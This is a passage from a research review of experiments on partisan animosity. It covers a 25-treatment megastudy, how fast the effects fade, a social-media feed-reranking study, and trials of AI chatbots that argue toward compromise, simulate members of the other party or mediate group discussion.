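The conspiracy experiments mostly measured belief, which is only weakly related to hostility. Social scientists have also spent years trying to change hostility itself, usually with short videos, articles and quizzes. Hardly any of these treatments involve AI, but they show how much partisan feeling can be shifted and how soon it moves back. Most aim to lower hostility, so there is much less evidence on raising it.

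### Twenty-five attempts to calm people down

The largest test of calming treatments began as an open competition, the Strengthening Democracy Challenge. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024), offered academics and activists cash prizes and co-authorship for ways to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans, support for breaking democratic rules, or support for political violence. They received 252 treatments from 419 people in 17 countries, chose 25 with help from a panel of experts, and tested them all in one experiment with 32,059 American partisans. A megastudy like this one measures every treatment with the same questions and against the same control group, so differences in results come from the treatments and not from how different teams ran their studies.

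The researchers averaged two measures of animosity, a feeling thermometer and how each participant divided 50 cents they had received with a stranger from the other party. People in the control group gave the stranger 17.6 cents on average. Their animosity averaged 68.1 out of 100, with an SD of 20.5.

Of the 25 treatments, 23 lowered animosity, and the average reduction across all 25 was 5.0 points. American partisans' animosity had risen by about 0.6 points a year between 1978 and 2016, so the average treatment reversed roughly eight years of the increase, at least temporarily. An earlier draft of the paper, *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans' Democratic Attitudes* (2022), reported that academics who study polarization had expected only 47% of the treatments to work, and practitioners 56%.

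People might have reported warmer feelings just to please the researchers. That is less likely because treated participants also gave the stranger more money, and the treatments that most improved thermometer ratings tended to increase giving the most. However, the average increase was only 2.2 cents, which is a small sacrifice.

Four treatments did clearly better than most of the others:

- A video of pairs of British people who disagree about politics and get on well anyway lowered animosity by 10.5 points.
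- An article arguing that the news media divide people for profit, and that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of it, lowered it by 10.2.
- A text about the national identity that both parties share lowered it by 9.2.
- A set of short videos in which Americans from different backgrounds talk about what others may miss about them, followed by a cartoon about democracy, lowered it by 9.0.

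Two of these treatments showed likable people, and the other two reminded participants of a group that both sides belong to. Most treatments that explained why opponents think as they do had small effects. For example, reading that opponents' views came from something they had suffered lowered animosity by only 2.1 points.

One of the 25 treatments was a chatbot that asked participants to guess where Democrats and Republicans stood on various issues, then told them how far apart the parties really were. It lowered animosity by 3.3 points, ranking sixteenth. Another treatment gave people similar information without a chatbot and lowered animosity by 3.4 points, so the chat format seems to have added nothing. This is weak evidence about current AI, because the experiment predates ChatGPT and the chatbot only collected guesses and returned answers. The ranking is more informative about which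 content reduces animosity. Facts about policy were not the most effective, though supplying more factual claims accounted for most of AI's advantage over human persuaders in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

### Why less animosity may not make democracy safer

The megastudy also measured antidemocratic attitudes, which were harder to change. Six treatments lowered support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election, by up to 5.8 points. Five lowered support for partisan violence, by up to 2.8 points. Both started much lower than animosity, at 26.5 points for undemocratic practices and 10.8 for violence.

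Different treatments worked best on these attitudes. Support for undemocratic practices fell most when participants guessed how many of their opponents backed such practices and then learned that few did. Support for violence fell most after participants watched a video of Democrats and Republicans discovering that the other side was less extreme, and thought less badly of them, than they had expected. Statements by politicians also helped. A 2020 advertisement in which the two candidates for governor of Utah promised to respect the result of their election lowered support for both undemocratic practices and violence by about two points.

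Four treatments increased support for undemocratic practices, though three of them also lowered animosity. One was the article about the exhausted majority, the second-best treatment for reducing dislike. Another asked people to write about someone from the other party whom they liked and respected. Different political groups drove the increase in each case, so Voelkel and colleagues doubt that there is a single cause.

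A fifth treatment, a video about countries where democracy had collapsed, backfired in another way. It was among the best treatments for reducing support for undemocratic practices, but it raised support for violence by 2.3 points. The increase came from the most conservative Republicans. The video ended with footage of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and the researchers suspect that this provoked them, since many Republicans regard that day's events as a legitimate protest.

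The researchers also checked whether, across the 25 treatments, those that lowered animosity most tended to lower support for undemocratic practices and for violence most. They measured this with a correlation, which is 1 if two sets of effects rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. Academics and practitioners had predicted correlations of about 0.5 for both attitudes, but the actual figures were 0.25 for undemocratic practices and −0.02 for violence. A treatment's effect on animosity was therefore almost no guide to its effect on support for violence.

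This makes sense if people support breaking the rules for reasons other than dislike. A resident of the divided town might come to like her neighbors in the other camp and still want to close their polling stations, because she expects them to close hers if they get the chance. Unlike a friendly video, a survey showing that few of them would do this addresses that expectation directly.

Voting is a partial exception. Participants also said whether they would vote for a candidate from their own party who had broken democratic rules, and the correlation with animosity was 0.56. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that dislike matters more here because abandoning a bad candidate helps the other side win. Only the four treatments with the largest effects on animosity also significantly reduced support for such candidates. The earlier laboratory treatments that Kleinfeld described, which reduced dislike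 without changing how people would vote, may therefore have been too weak.

Survey answers about violence are an imperfect guide to violent acts. Democrats in the megastudy expressed slightly more support for partisan violence than Republicans did, but Kleinfeld found that violent acts came overwhelmingly from the right.

### How fast the calm wears off

About two weeks later, the team surveyed 8,644 people again, including participants from ten of the treatments that had lowered animosity. Six of the ten still had a significant effect, but on average only 32% of the original reduction in animosity remained. Only 7% of the reduction in support for undemocratic practices remained. About half of the reduction in support for violence remained, though the original reduction was small.

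In *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies and found that the effects faded faster than in the megastudy. The average treatment lowered animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, close to the megastudy's 5.0, but the effect faded within two weeks. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, three-quarters of it was gone after one week. The megastudy may have found slower decay partly because Voelkel's team followed up mainly its strongest treatments.

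Holliday and colleagues then tried to strengthen the treatments' effects. In an experiment with 3,500 people, they combined several treatments in one sitting. In another, with more than 5,000, they repeated treatments over time. Neither approach produced substantially larger or longer-lasting reductions in hostility.

The failure of stacking may limit the calming team in the town more than the decay does. With a large budget, the team can return to people once the effect wears off, and if each visit restores the original effect, it can keep hostility a few points lower than it would otherwise be. But if a second treatment adds little to the first, spending more on each person won't reduce hostility much further. There is no equivalent test of stacking for treatments that raise hostility, so it is unknown whether they have the same limit.

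The sociologist Turgut Keskintürk welcomed the results in *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity* (2025) as a "long-overdue correction" to research on polarization. Voelkel and colleagues, who ran the megastudy, had already answered part of the criticism. They wrote that they wanted to learn which general strategies move people, not to find a single online treatment with large and lasting effects. Others could then apply those strategies more strongly and more often, for example through political speeches, schools or the ranking of social media feeds. Holliday and colleagues agree that online treatments are valuable for testing psychological mechanisms, but deny that the treatments alone are a scalable way to reduce conflict in a whole society.

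The two teams largely agree on the numbers but disagree about whether the effects of a stronger and more constant treatment would last. The booster experiment suggests they wouldn't, but it isn't conclusive, because seeing a treatment again is a much smaller change than living for years with politicians who speak respectfully of their opponents. Dartmouth also reports that the researchers consider genuine dialogue the most effective tool available, though hard to scale. Most of the treatments in the two studies were things to read or watch, so how quickly their effects faded may not predict how long the effects of a real conversation last.

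Even the initial effect can vary. In *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA*, Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) retested the megastudy's winning video, originally a beer advertisement, by showing it to about half of 1,002 Americans in September 2024, during a bitter presidential campaign. The video had reduced animosity by about half a standard deviation (SD) in the megastudy, but in the retest it increased liking for opponents by only 0.14 SD and feelings of closeness to them by 0.20 SD. The new study used different questions, some about anger and irritation, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the drop is large, and a team trying to calm partisans would also have to work during election campaigns.

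The same study measured behavior with a "nastiness game." Person A receives $2.50 and can keep it or pass it to person B. If A passes it on, B decides whether A gets $3.75 or nothing. B keeps the $2.50 either way, so the only motive for leaving A with nothing is to harm A. One participant in ten played for real money. The share who chose to leave a political opponent with nothing was 28.5% without the video and 21.9% with it, a useful reduction for a four-minute advertisement. But the video didn't significantly increase people's willingness to trust an opponent with their own money, and it didn't clearly reduce the number who were nasty to opponents but fair to their own side.

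### Changing what people believe about their opponents

In the megastudy, correcting false beliefs about the other party produced the largest reductions in both antidemocratic attitudes. Such corrections are also where the truth most obviously helps people trying to reduce conflict. However, later work suggests the approach is fragile.

Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, analyzed surveys that followed 9,810 people over time. People's perceptions of the other party varied a great deal from one survey to the next, which the researchers took as a sign that these perceptions are weakly held and unlikely to be a major cause of hostility. They also estimated that, for many people, normal variation would far outweigh the effect of a correction within a month. They then reviewed 67 statistical tests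 from earlier studies of corrections and judged the evidence weak.

In experiments with 2,846 Americans, researchers changed participants' perceptions of the other party's demographics, policy views and support for undemocratic practices. These changes had no consistent effect on participants' own animosity, support for violence or support for undemocratic practices.

If changing such perceptions has so little effect on hostility, an inflaming team might also gain little by inventing damning figures about the other side. Other kinds of inflammatory message could work better, such as a rumor that the other camp's leaders had stolen the repair money. Unlike a statistic about millions of strangers, that rumor would have a victim and a villain, and would accuse someone of wronging the reader.

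These experiments still conflict with the megastudy, where a correction lowered support for undemocratic practices by 5.8 points. The wording may matter, or the effect may be real but easily lost. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, tested the second possibility by giving people a correction along with either reasons to doubt it or a conflicting account. The correction then had no effect.

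Druckman's experiment is closer to the contest between the two teams than most of this research is. In a typical study, participants give the calming message their full attention and see nothing that opposes it. In the town, the inflaming team would answer every reassuring survey, and raising doubts about the survey might be enough. None of these studies tested the reverse case, in which people read an inflammatory message together with a good rebuttal. The corrective conversations in the conspiracy experiments suggest that a rebuttal can work well, but they came after the false claims and dealt with belief rather than hostility.

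The nastiness game is also an unusually direct test of whether partisans misjudge each other. In the second of their three studies, Fetchenhauer and colleagues asked 494 participants how many political opponents would reward their trust. Participants guessed 36% on average, while 66% of them did reward an opponent. They also underestimated their own side, guessing 68% when the true figure was 92%. Most of the 30-point error about opponents was therefore general pessimism about people rather than suspicion of the other party, which suggests a less partisan correction that the calming team could try.

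### Turning hostility up

Few experiments try to make partisans angrier. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tried to make some partisans angrier and similar ones less angry by changing what appeared in their social media feeds. They recruited American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. *Science* published the final version as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025).

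Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed each time they opened it. A language model, GPT-3.5, scored every political post on eight attitudes taken from the megastudy, including partisan animosity, support for violence and distrust of people in general. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Before they changed anything, about a tenth of what participants saw was hostile by this measure.

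The experiment lasted ten days, and the first three served as a baseline. For the remaining seven, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one treated group and added hostile posts for the other, taken from the feeds of participants on the same political side. Each treated group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. In total, 1,256 people finished the study.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
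|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Posts moved per person per day | 85.4 down | 10.9 up |
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party, day after the study | +2.11 (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, asked within the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |

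All the effects in the table are in points on scales from 0 to 100. On the final survey, feelings moved by a little over two points in each direction, which Piccardi and colleagues compare with about three years of change in national polarization. The intervals are wide, and either effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large as estimated. People probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because 74% reported no change in their experience of X and the others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made.

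Showing one group about four more hostile posts a day cooled their feelings toward the other party about as much as showing another group about 15 fewer warmed theirs. These are rough estimates based on averages. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of which would have been hostile without the experiment's changes.

That comparison doesn't strongly support the force premise, even though it implies that each added post had about four or five times the effect of each removed one. The intervals are so wide that the true ratio could be very different. The added posts were also unusually hostile, since the extension drew them from the 100 highest-scoring posts available, while the posts it pushed down were whatever X had recommended. And the first few hostile posts of the day may matter more than the fifteenth. If so, removing most of them would have a small effect per post,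 even if inflaming people were no easier than calming them.

A more basic problem with treating the experiment as a contest between two kinds of message is that neither group received anything designed to calm them. Both halves of the study measured the effect of hostile posts, one by adding them and the other by reducing exposure to them. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that the team hadn't removed anything from the feeds, only moved it. Anyone trying to calm partisans only by hiding hostile posts will soon run out of posts to hide, and this experiment had already cut exposure by nine-tenths. Someone inflaming conflict could add many more than four hostile posts a day, though the experiment didn't test whether that would keep raising hostility.

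The best calming video in the megastudy reduced animosity by 10.5 points in a few minutes, while a week of extra hostile posts raised it by about 2.5. But the megastudy questioned people right after the treatment, whereas Piccardi's team waited until the day after the experiment ended. The video was also the best of 25 treatments, which experts had already picked from 252. Researchers hadn't selected the inflammatory posts this way, although some of the people who wrote them may have had plenty of practice at writing such posts.

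### Less room to rise

A second reason not to compare the raw numbers is that animosity in the megastudy's control group already averaged 68.1 out of 100, which left more room to lower it than to raise it. If two equally skilled teams each moved people a tenth of the way toward their end of the scale, the calming team would lower animosity by 6.8 points and the inflaming team would raise it by 3.2. Comparing only the points would make calming look about twice as powerful.

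The same reasoning applies to Piccardi's results. If the participants started near the megastudy's average, the extra hostile posts moved them about 8% of the way to maximum hostility, while hiding hostile posts moved them about 3% of the way to none. The two raw effects were nearly equal, but as a share of the distance left to each end of the scale, the inflaming effect is more than twice as large.

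This correction may not be warranted, though. It is fair if the limit lies in the questionnaire, because someone who already rates the other party at zero can come to hate it more and the thermometer won't register the change. But many partisans may already dislike their opponents about as much as they ever will, whatever anyone tells them. In that case the inflaming team has less left to achieve, and calming has an advantage in a society that is already bitterly divided. The thermometer alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could learn more from measures with no obvious maximum, such as how much of their own money people will give up to hurt an opponent.

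The reverse is true of antidemocratic attitudes. Support for violence averaged 10.8, so it has much more room to rise than to fall. Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, likewise found that majorities of both parties opposed political violence and every violation of democratic norms they asked about. Persuasion meant to inflame therefore has the most room to shift the attitudes closest to actual conflict.

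Support for political violence has room to rise, but most people who reject it may reject it firmly, which would make it hard to raise. In the megastudy, a video about collapsing democracies accidentally raised support for violence by 2.3 points, almost as much as the best treatment lowered it (2.8 points). Both were meant to lower it. A single backfire is weak evidence, but someone trying to raise support for violence might raise it by more.

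### How long induced hostility lasts

To tell whether hostility outlasts calm, we need to know how fast each fades, and researchers have measured this only for calm, which fades by two-thirds or more within two weeks. None of these experiments tracked induced hostility for that long. Piccardi and colleagues asked their final questions the day after the study ended and say they don't know whether the effects persist. In that final survey, participants' colder feelings toward the other party still showed up clearly. The extra anger and sadness they had reported while scrolling no longer did, though the survey asked about their emotions over the previous week.

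Research ethics explains much of the gap. Researchers can invite hundreds of people to compete at reducing partisan hostility, but no university would approve a contest to increase it. Piccardi's team justified its inflammatory treatment partly by noting that it showed people only posts already circulating on X. Experiments that increase hostility therefore use mild treatments, and if researchers use false claims, they must correct them soon afterward. These practices protect participants, but they also make inflammatory effects look weaker or shorter-lived than they might be outside the laboratory.

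The evidence is indirect and mixed. One view is that each person has a usual level of hostility, set by the news they follow, the leaders they trust and the people around them, and that they drift back to it after any disturbance. If so, an inflaming message should wear off about as fast as a calming one. The group that saw fewer hostile posts fits this view, since its members felt warmer than the control group after only a week. Some of their earlier hostility may have depended on seeing provocative posts every day and faded when they saw fewer. But the control group may instead have grown colder during a heated stretch of the campaign while the treated group stayed the same.

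A political environment that rewards outrage is hard to accept as the whole explanation for why calming treatments fade so quickly. Sean Westwood, a coauthor of *Why Depolarization is Hard*, told Dartmouth that efforts to calm individuals face "a powerful, unending tide" as long as outrage wins votes and viewers. On this opposing view, the environment works only against calm, so calm would fade quickly while anger would be constantly reinforced. But the Dartmouth article puts the rise in partisan animosity between the 2016 and 2020 elections at 7%, or less than two points a year, while the average calming treatment loses about four points in a week. Pressure that raises animosity so slowly can't be what erases the treatments' effects so fast, unless it mostly holds people at their usual level. If it does, it should also bring them back down after they have been inflamed.

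Hostility could still last longer if people act on it. Fetchenhauer and colleagues suggest a vicious cycle in which someone who receives no trust, or whose trust goes unrewarded, takes it as an insult and treats the next person worse. In their second study, many of those who left an opponent with nothing believed they ought to do so, so guilt may not be enough to interrupt the cycle. A survey participant who gets angry at a post and closes the browser doesn't start such a cycle, but a resident who insults a neighbor over a post may give the neighbor a reason to stay angry long after the post is forgotten. Kindness can spread in the same way, and the researchers didn't measure either process over time.

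Part of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Researchers could run a study like Piccardi's and survey the participants again after two weeks and two months, without exposing them to anything worse than the posts already on X. The main obstacle is recruiting enough people. With 529 people in the inflaming half of Piccardi's study, the estimate had a margin of error of about 2.3 points. To detect a remaining effect of one point, researchers would need a margin of error below one point, which by a rough calculation would take at least 2,800 people in that half alone.

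## AI conversations designed to reduce hostility

Most treatments in the megastudy showed everyone in a group the same video or text. A chatbot can respond to what each person thinks, and researchers have begun testing whether that makes it better at reducing political hostility. The megastudy's treatments lowered animosity by 5.4 points on average, and most of that reduction was gone within a week. AI conversations could improve on that without having a large or long-lasting effect.

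### Arguing people toward the middle

The most direct method is to argue for a compromise. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested this on the issue of American support for Ukraine. Participants chose a position from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win), with 4 meaning the current level of support. Walter excluded people who chose 4, and the remaining 811 talked to GPT-4o for about six minutes. For roughly half of them, Walter instructed the model to move them to 4 and gave it fact-checked arguments for each direction. The arguments included the risk of nuclear escalation, for people who wanted more aid, and American exporters' dependence on a stable Europe, for people who wanted less.

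In this group, 32.8% moved toward the middle, compared with 9.1% of the control group. On average, the group ended up 0.39 scale points closer to the middle than the control group did (d of about 0.42), which Walter describes as a fall in polarization of about 20 percentage points. The effect was still statistically significant a month later, in a follow-up survey that Walter disguised as an unrelated study.

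Feelings changed much less. Participants said they better understood people with very different views on Ukraine, but they didn't report liking those people measurably more or sharing more moral values with them. There may have been little hostility to reduce, since participants rated such people just over 50 on a 100-point feeling thermometer before the conversation, which is roughly neutral. Partisans in the megastudy felt much colder toward the other party.

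The chatbot in Walter's control group had instructions to validate people's existing opinions and make them more confident. Participants enjoyed and trusted this chatbot more than the one that argued with them. Yet after six minutes of agreement, only 6.7% had moved further from the middle, and the gap between liberals and conservatives had hardly changed. However, someone trying to inflame conflict would do more than agree. The choice of control may also have made the persuading chatbot look somewhat more effective than it would have next to a neutral one.

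In a second experiment, on immigration, some participants talked to the chatbot, some talked to a person who would earn $1 for moving them toward the middle, and some only read the list of arguments that the chatbot and the human persuaders had. All three groups moved roughly 10 percentage points closer to the middle, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The experiment had no group without persuasion, so some of the movement may have been random drift by people who had started away from the middle.

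AI did less well here than in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where it beat champion debaters largely by supplying more facts. Walter's chatbot also made more arguments than the human persuaders (a median of five against three), but in the AI conversations each additional argument was associated with slightly less movement. The chatbot had a list of ten arguments, five for each side, so it may have soon run out of new ones. People moved more when they reported learning something and trusted the source, which suggests that more arguments help only while they are still informative.

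In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found a similar split between positions and feelings. They used GPT-4 to try to change people's minds about immigration in one experiment and about politics in school classrooms in another, each with more than 1,800 participants. Some participants read a single message, either generic or tailored to them. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued with them or asked questions that encouraged them to find their own reasons to change. Attitudes generally moved by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and conversations persuaded people no better than the generic message.

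The researchers also measured democratic reciprocity, the willingness to see opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect. It rose only after the conversations about schools, in which the model had often argued for tolerance of different views. After the other conversations, people moved closer to their opponents' position but did not respect them more.

A chatbot's manner may affect people's feelings toward those who disagree with them more than it affects their positions. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, had chatbots argue against the most polarized views of 1,035 Americans on subjects such as gun regulation. Some chatbots were firm and direct. Others were more receptive, acknowledging the person's view and hedging their own claims, and most of these also asked questions. Both kinds made people's positions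 less extreme than a non-political chat did, but the receptive chatbots also left people warmer toward humans who disagreed with them and more willing to talk to them. People knew throughout that they were talking to an AI, so this added effect apparently did not depend on believing that a person was listening.

### Talking to a stand-in for the other party

A chatbot can also be designed to reduce hostility without arguing for any position. Decades of research suggest that friendly contact between groups reduces prejudice, but opposing partisans tend to avoid each other. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) tested a substitute they call synthetic contact, a conversation with a chatbot that plays a typical member of the other party. In the town, a resident could ask a simulated member of the other camp why anyone would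 want to close the older school.

The researchers ran five studies with 3,960 American partisans. To measure how much people dislike talking to someone from the other party, they first had participants choose repeatedly between a three-minute conversation about immigration with such a person and some number of minutes reflecting on their own death. Participants then had to do whatever they had picked last. On average, they found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death when the partner was human, and 5.06 minutes when it was an AI. Even the AI conversation therefore seemed worse than thinking about death for the same length of time.

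People who had the conversation became considerably warmer toward the other party. In one study, which had no control group, 500 Democrats and Republicans spent ten minutes learning what the other party thinks about the environment, and their warmth toward that party rose by 4.3 points. In two others, warmth was about 12 points higher after ten minutes of synthetic contact, and 9.8 points higher after five, than after a chat about whether cats or dogs are better (d = 0.58 and 0.46).

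These two studies included only Democrats, and both were about the environment, a subject on which Democrats badly misjudge Republicans' views. They thought the average Republican opposed green products, but the average Republican moderately supported them. The effects may be smaller for Republicans, or on subjects where people already know roughly what the other side thinks.

The chatbots took more extreme positions than the partisans they represented. On a scale from 1 to 5 where higher scores mean greener attitudes, the simulated Republican scored 3.08, while real Republicans averaged 3.73. The simulated Democrat scored 4.58, compared with 4.15 for real Democrats. Democrats could still learn from the simulated Republican because its score was closer to real Republicans' average than their own guesses were. Republicans' improvement is harder to explain, because their average guess about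 Democrats was already more accurate than the chatbot. Perhaps some Republicans had guessed much too high and others much too low, and the conversation corrected both.

An exaggerating chatbot could do harm on subjects where people start with an accurate picture of their opponents. Someone who wanted to inflame conflict could also make it exaggerate on purpose by having it play a contemptuous, extreme opponent. None of the five studies tested this inflammatory version of synthetic contact.

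Lira Luttges and colleagues think synthetic contact works mainly by giving people information that contradicts their stereotypes. When an AI model rated all the conversations, the simulated partisans differed from the cats-and-dogs chatbot more in how much they contradicted stereotypes than in how friendly they were. That difference was almost inevitable, because a chatbot discussing pets is unlikely to say anything surprising about Republicans. Better evidence is that people whose beliefs about the other party became more accurate also tended to warm to it more. But this is only a correlation, and it conflicts with the experiments by Dias and colleagues, in which changing people's perceptions of the other party had no consistent effect on animosity.

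Synthetic contact also had a small effect on behavior. After five minutes with a simulated opponent, 67% of participants chose to talk to a real one for three minutes instead of thinking about death, compared with 61% after the chat about pets. Participants had to do what they chose, which makes this result more convincing than a survey answer. The effect would matter most if the warmth that AI produces lasted just long enough to get people into real conversations, which might reduce hostility more. But the researchers cite earlier work in which human opponents grew less hostile after talking about a shared experience and not after debating their disagreements, so the benefit would depend heavily on the topic.

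In the study designed to measure durability, the effect on warmth fell from 9.8 points to 1.0 within a week (d = 0.46 to 0.05) and was no longer distinguishable from zero. When the researchers pooled this study with a follow-up of the other all-Democrat experiment, they found a small remaining effect (d = 0.12), which was larger among the more extreme half of participants (d = 0.26). Synthetic contact initially had nearly twice the effect of the average older treatment, but after a week its effect was no larger than the roughly 1.4 points that would have remained from the older treatment.

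### Unexpected opinions and swapped sides

Conversations might reduce hostility by challenging people's assumptions about which opinions go with which party. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 1,983 American partisans. Each picked an issue and discussed it with a chatbot that played a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The comparison group talked to a simulated member of their own party who agreed with them. The researchers measured affective polarization as warmth toward one's own party minus warmth toward the other.

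An opponent who agreed narrowed this gap by 5.3 points, mostly by making people warmer toward the other party. An ally who disagreed narrowed it by 3.1 points, but mostly by making people cooler toward their own. In the town, disagreeing allies might leave residents less attached to their own side and about as hostile to the other as before. That would narrow the gap, but it probably wouldn't count as reducing conflict.

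A chatbot opponent who disagreed, as people expect, also seemed to reduce polarization at first, but the effect disappeared when Kim and colleagues counted only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. This may help explain why synthetic contact worked, since the simulated Republicans in those studies also pleasantly surprised Democrats by being more pro-environment than they expected.

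Surprises have drawbacks, though. Participants were most satisfied when an ally agreed with them. A simulated opponent who agrees with everyone also misrepresents real opponents. A team that wants to reduce hostility without misleading people could use this method only where many opponents really do hold the surprising view.

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own view on a political issue. Most debated GPT-5.1, which took the opposite side, while 58 wrote an essay alone.

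The researchers expected hostility to fall more when people argued against their own view, but it fell more when they argued for it (d = 0.21). This is probably because the AI fluently defends what people believe when they play devil's advocate, while people who argue their own side hear a good case against it. A collaborative tone made playing devil's advocate work better but made no significant difference for people arguing their own side.

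When participants returned two weeks later, their hostility had rebounded, but the second session used a different issue, so it wasn't a clean test of whether the reduction lasted. People who had argued the other side reported a small increase in their general tendency to take others' perspectives (d = 0.17). The increase appeared between the sessions, not during them, and the researchers suggest that people kept thinking about the arguments they had made. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated.

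Overall, the AI conversations didn't reduce hostility significantly more than writing an essay, but with only 58 essay writers, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Arguing for one's own side with the AI lowered support for democratic norms compared with writing the same arguments alone (d = 0.35). As in the megastudy, a treatment that improved feelings toward opponents could worsen attitudes to democracy.

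### Helping opponents talk to each other

In all of these designs the AI takes the place of a human opponent, but it can also help human opponents talk to each other, one of the earliest uses researchers tested. In October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, matched 1,574 Americans for live text conversations with someone who disagreed with them about gun regulation. In some pairs, GPT-3 intercepted one person's messages and suggested other ways to phrase them. The suggestions restated the other person's point, acknowledged that it was legitimate to hold a different view, or made the message more polite. The writer could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion.

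People accepted two-thirds of the suggestions. The assistance improved people's ratings of the conversation and increased their respect for opponents in general, mainly among those who received the reworded messages. Their positions on guns didn't measurably change. The conversations were short, and only 44% of participants were in ones that reached the planned length. In the group's 2025 experiments, by contrast, positions changed but respect mostly didn't.

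Later work suggests that AI can improve the tone of whole groups. In an experiment reported in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), people discussed controversial subjects in small groups and could regroup between rounds. AI suggestions that accounted for relationships within a group made people less likely to sort themselves by opinion. People who used the suggestions more often were no more likely to end up in more diverse groups, so the benefit may have come from the group's overall tone.

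AI can make political discussion less hostile without bringing positions closer. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that replies written with help from ChatGPT made an online community less hostile and less toxic, whatever the commenters' politics. The replies also leaned further toward the politics of the posts they answered, which increased ideological polarization. The evidence is valuable because it comes from real discussions, but it covers only how people wrote, not how readers felt about the people writing.

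The best-known AI mediator, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, uses a language model to draft statements that a group might endorse, based on its members' written opinions on a question. The members criticize the draft, and the model revises it. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), researchers tested the system in 2023 with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, who preferred its statements to those written by human mediators and rated them clearer and fairer.

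*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were also less divided on the issue after using AI mediation. The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, but the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than that. This might make a compromise easier for the minority to accept, though the majority could reasonably object. The results measure agreement, so they don't show whether people who found common ground also disliked each other less.

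There is some evidence from deployed systems, but it concerns less ambitious tools. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes a test on the participation platform adhocracy+, where an AI that recommended comments increased participation and improved users' opinion of the discussion. However, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* cites a study in which some groups were less willing to join a discussion if AI was involved.

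### Whether positions outlast feelings

AI conversations can match or sometimes beat the older treatments, at least for a few minutes. Their immediate effects on warmth toward the other party range from about 4 to 12 points, compared with 10.5 for the best video in the megastudy. The 12-point result comes from Democrats on a favorable subject, so it doesn't prove that a good chatbot increases warmth more than a good video does.

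It's also unclear how much the conversation itself contributes. A written list of arguments was as effective as a chatbot at changing positions in Walter's experiment, and a generic message was as effective as a conversation in Argyle's. The evidence for conversation is somewhat better for feelings, which receptive chatbots improved and blunt ones did not. In Walter's immigration experiment, people who read the arguments or discussed them with a human came away understanding their opponents less, while people who talked to the AI did not.

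The studies that followed people up seem to show that positions last longer than feelings:

| Treatment | What changed | Right after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arguing for the middle on Ukraine | Distance from the middle (7-point scale) | −0.39 | Still significant after a month |
| Synthetic contact, five minutes | Warmth toward Republicans | +9.8 points | +1.0 after a week, not significant |
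| Simulated opponent who agrees | Gap in warmth between the parties | −5.3 points | Not significant after a month |
| Simulated opponent who agrees | Perceived distance from opponents on the issue | −11.3 points | Not significant after a month |
| Simulated ally who disagrees | Perceived distance from own party on the issue | +5.4 points | +3.9 after a month |

Debunking has lasting effects on conspiracy beliefs, which also fits this pattern. But most of these comparisons are between studies that differ in subject, length and measures. Walter's chatbot barely changed feelings in the first place, so that experiment can't show that feelings fade faster than positions.

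Kim and colleagues provide a better test because they followed several outcomes in the same people, and their results only partly fit the pattern. Changes in people's factual beliefs about their opponents' positions faded along with the changes in their feelings. The experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories is another exception, since about half of the change in both belief and favorability remained after a month. Changes in policy attitudes don't last indefinitely either, since most of AI's effect on them in Hackenburg's experiments had gone months later.

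The effects of debunking may last because people hear little afterward that contradicts it, and the same could be true of the changes that lasted here. Partisans see news about the other party constantly, so their feelings about it and their beliefs about its views have many chances to revert. They may hear much less about disagreement within their own party. This explanation fits most of the results, but none of the experiments tested it.

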